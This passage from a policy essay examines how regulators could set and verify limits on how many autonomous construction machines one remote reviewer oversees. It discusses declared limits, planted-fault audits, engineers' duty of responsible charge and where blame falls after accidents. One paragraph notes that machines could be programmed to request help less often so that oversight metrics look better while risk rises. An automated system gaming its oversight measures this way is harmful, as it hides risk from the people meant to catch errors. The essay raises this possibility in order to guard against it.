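A performance rule lets a company match its staffing to how much help the machines need. It also covers causes of harm that no staffing level can fix, such as a map with the wrong boundary.

Proving the result is the difficult part, because deaths are so rare. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo's taxis cover that distance in about 16 months. A construction project would finish long before it could produce comparable evidence, and its fleet would change several times along the way.

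Less serious events provide evidence sooner, but the companies hold the data. Markey (2026) asked the US road safety regulator to investigate remote assistance after seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. He accepts that remote operators are not inherently unsafe and may be an important safeguard. The Ohio Department of Transportation's *Regulatory Assessment for Remote Assistance and Remote Driving* (2026) is a year-long study, due in February 2027, of how a state might regulate the practice.

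Companies have refused to disclose information when the law didn't require it, but the law could require it. China's trial guidelines require vehicles to send key operating data to the authorities in real time and to save data from at least the last 90 seconds before an accident, including any remote commands. A regulator can receive such data without publishing it, which would answer most objections about trade secrets.

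### A declared limit

Requiring each company to declare its own limit and support it with measurements would offer some of the advantages of both approaches. The company would state how many machines one reviewer may oversee, for which work and in which conditions. It would report how often the machines request help, how long they wait for it and what share of planted faults the reviewers catch. If these measurements got worse, the permitted number of machines per reviewer would fall.

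In the worked case, requests alone limit each reviewer to 21 machines at 70% utilisation. If rain doubles the requests, the limit drops to ten, and the contractor has to stop machines or call in more reviewers. A fixed limit of 25 machines per reviewer would have been too high with or without rain.

The calculation has to include all of a reviewer's work, or companies will declare limits far too high. If requests fell to one per machine per shift, a limit based only on requests would allow 105 machines per reviewer. Including the approvals and alerts from the worked case lowers that limit to just under 28.

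A contractor could also reduce requests by programming the machines to ask less often, which would improve the measured results while the machines took more risks. The rule therefore needs the third measurement, and someone other than the contractor should choose the planted faults. One shift's results would not be enough. Catching 42 of 60 planted faults in one shift wouldn't prove that reviewers met a legal minimum of 60%, but catching 210 of 300 over five shifts would, because the plausible range for their catch rate would narrow to between 65% and 75%.

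Nuclear regulation offers a precedent for setting a legal minimum while allowing exceptions supported by evidence. US rules set minimum numbers of licensed operators for conventional reactors. NuScale, which designs small reactors, wanted one crew to run up to 12 of them from a single control room, and tested crews in a simulator under normal and emergency conditions. In 2021, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted a minimum of three licensed operators for all 12. The existing legal minimum still applied to everyone else.

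The same approach could work for construction. A contractor without measurements would start with a low fixed ratio and could raise it as it gathered evidence. Shanghai's draft rules for testing autonomous vehicles already vary supervision with the level of automation, the risk of the road and the stage of the project. BSI's *Remote support for low speed automated driving systems* covers vehicles on fixed routes and specifies when remote monitoring, assistance or driving must begin. Similar rules for haul trucks would make companies' measurements easier to compare.

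The main objection to declared limits is that the regulator would need expertise in queues, sampling and planted faults, and could become a bottleneck, as Britain's Building Safety Regulator did. To avoid this, the law could let a declaration take effect as soon as the contractor files it, with random audits and heavy penalties for false data. A regulator too small to do even those audits would be better off with a fixed ratio, because inspecting for compliance matters more than having a precise rule.

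### Signing for what a machine has built

Staffing rules apply to companies, but an engineer who signs off on work also takes on a personal duty. In the United States, a licensed engineer may sign off only on engineering work over which they had "responsible charge". The model law that state licensing boards draw on defines this as direct control and personal supervision.

In its position statement on the term, the National Society of Professional Engineers says that the engineer must make the engineering decisions, or direct and control the people who make them, and should be involved from the beginning of the work to the end. Reviewing documents that someone else has finished doesn't count. Florida's engineering board requires engineers to be able to answer questions about the decisions in enough detail to show that they understood them.

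A reviewer with ten seconds per decision would fail that test. In the worked case, each of the twelve reviewers would sign off on 2,500 decisions in a ten-hour shift. If one of those was a roller's decision to stop after six passes, and a lawyer asked months later why six was enough, the reviewer could say only that the record had appeared on the screen.

More time alone would not solve the problem, because a reviewer who spent four minutes on the same record but had no part in setting the roller's target would still be reviewing someone else's finished work. The duty therefore depends at least as much on what the engineer did before the shift as on how long the review takes. An engineer might have chosen the stiffness target, approved a trial section, decided where technicians would dig test holes and had the power to stop the roller. When that roller stops after six passes, it does so because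 of a decision the engineer has already made. Engineers who sign for roads built by human crews are in much the same position, since nobody expects them to watch every pass.

The roller could not change the target on that basis. If its software lowered the target because the soil seemed unusual, or if an excavator changed the order of digging beside a wall, the machine would be making an engineering decision on its own. An engineer should make those decisions at a hold point. Choosing where a truck waits is not an engineering decision, so nobody needs to be in responsible charge of it.

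Licensing boards may not accept this reasoning. They developed the duty for engineers who direct other people, and a junior engineer can object to an instruction or notice that the ground looks wrong. A roller can only follow its rule, so an engineer who relies on machines needs tests and escalation rules to catch the problems a junior engineer would have raised. If the contractor won't pay for them, the engineer should refuse to sign.

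### Who gets the blame

After an accident, people tend to blame whoever was closest to the controls. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called that person a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the operator of an automated system may similarly absorb the moral and legal blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the company that built it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, where public accounts emphasised operators' mistakes more than the design of the systems that confused them.

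Her argument partly fits a 2018 case in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car struck and killed a woman walking her bicycle across the road. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The driver was partly to blame, because federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to prevent complacency. A reviewer in the worked case has 25 machines to watch, compared with the driver's one car.

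Courts are unlikely to let a company blame the machine itself. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a Canadian tribunal in 2024 rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A company that can't blame the machine may be more likely to blame the nearest employee.

Blycha and colleagues would place more of the responsibility on directors and officials. They argue that unpredictable behaviour by AI agents is now a foreseeable risk, so a director or official could not responsibly authorise the use of agents without limits on what they may do and a way to withdraw their authority. Their definition of an agent includes autonomous vehicles and robots. California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI may test part of this argument, since the state alleges that the company developed and tested powerful models without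 adequate safeguards and monitoring.

On a construction project, the equivalent decision is the staffing plan. A manager who assigns 25 machines to one reviewer knows, or could easily calculate, that answering requests alone will take more time than the reviewer has. If the reviewer then wrongly approves a request, the manager's decision before the shift was the more important mistake.

A fixed legal ratio could weaken this argument. If the law allowed one reviewer for 25 machines, the contractor could point to its compliance and blame the reviewer for the error. A declared limit produces better evidence, because the records would show how many requests were waiting and how long the reviewer had for each. The law could also give reviewers the right to report that they are over the limit. The contractor would then have to stop machines or accept responsibility for whatever the reviewer misses.
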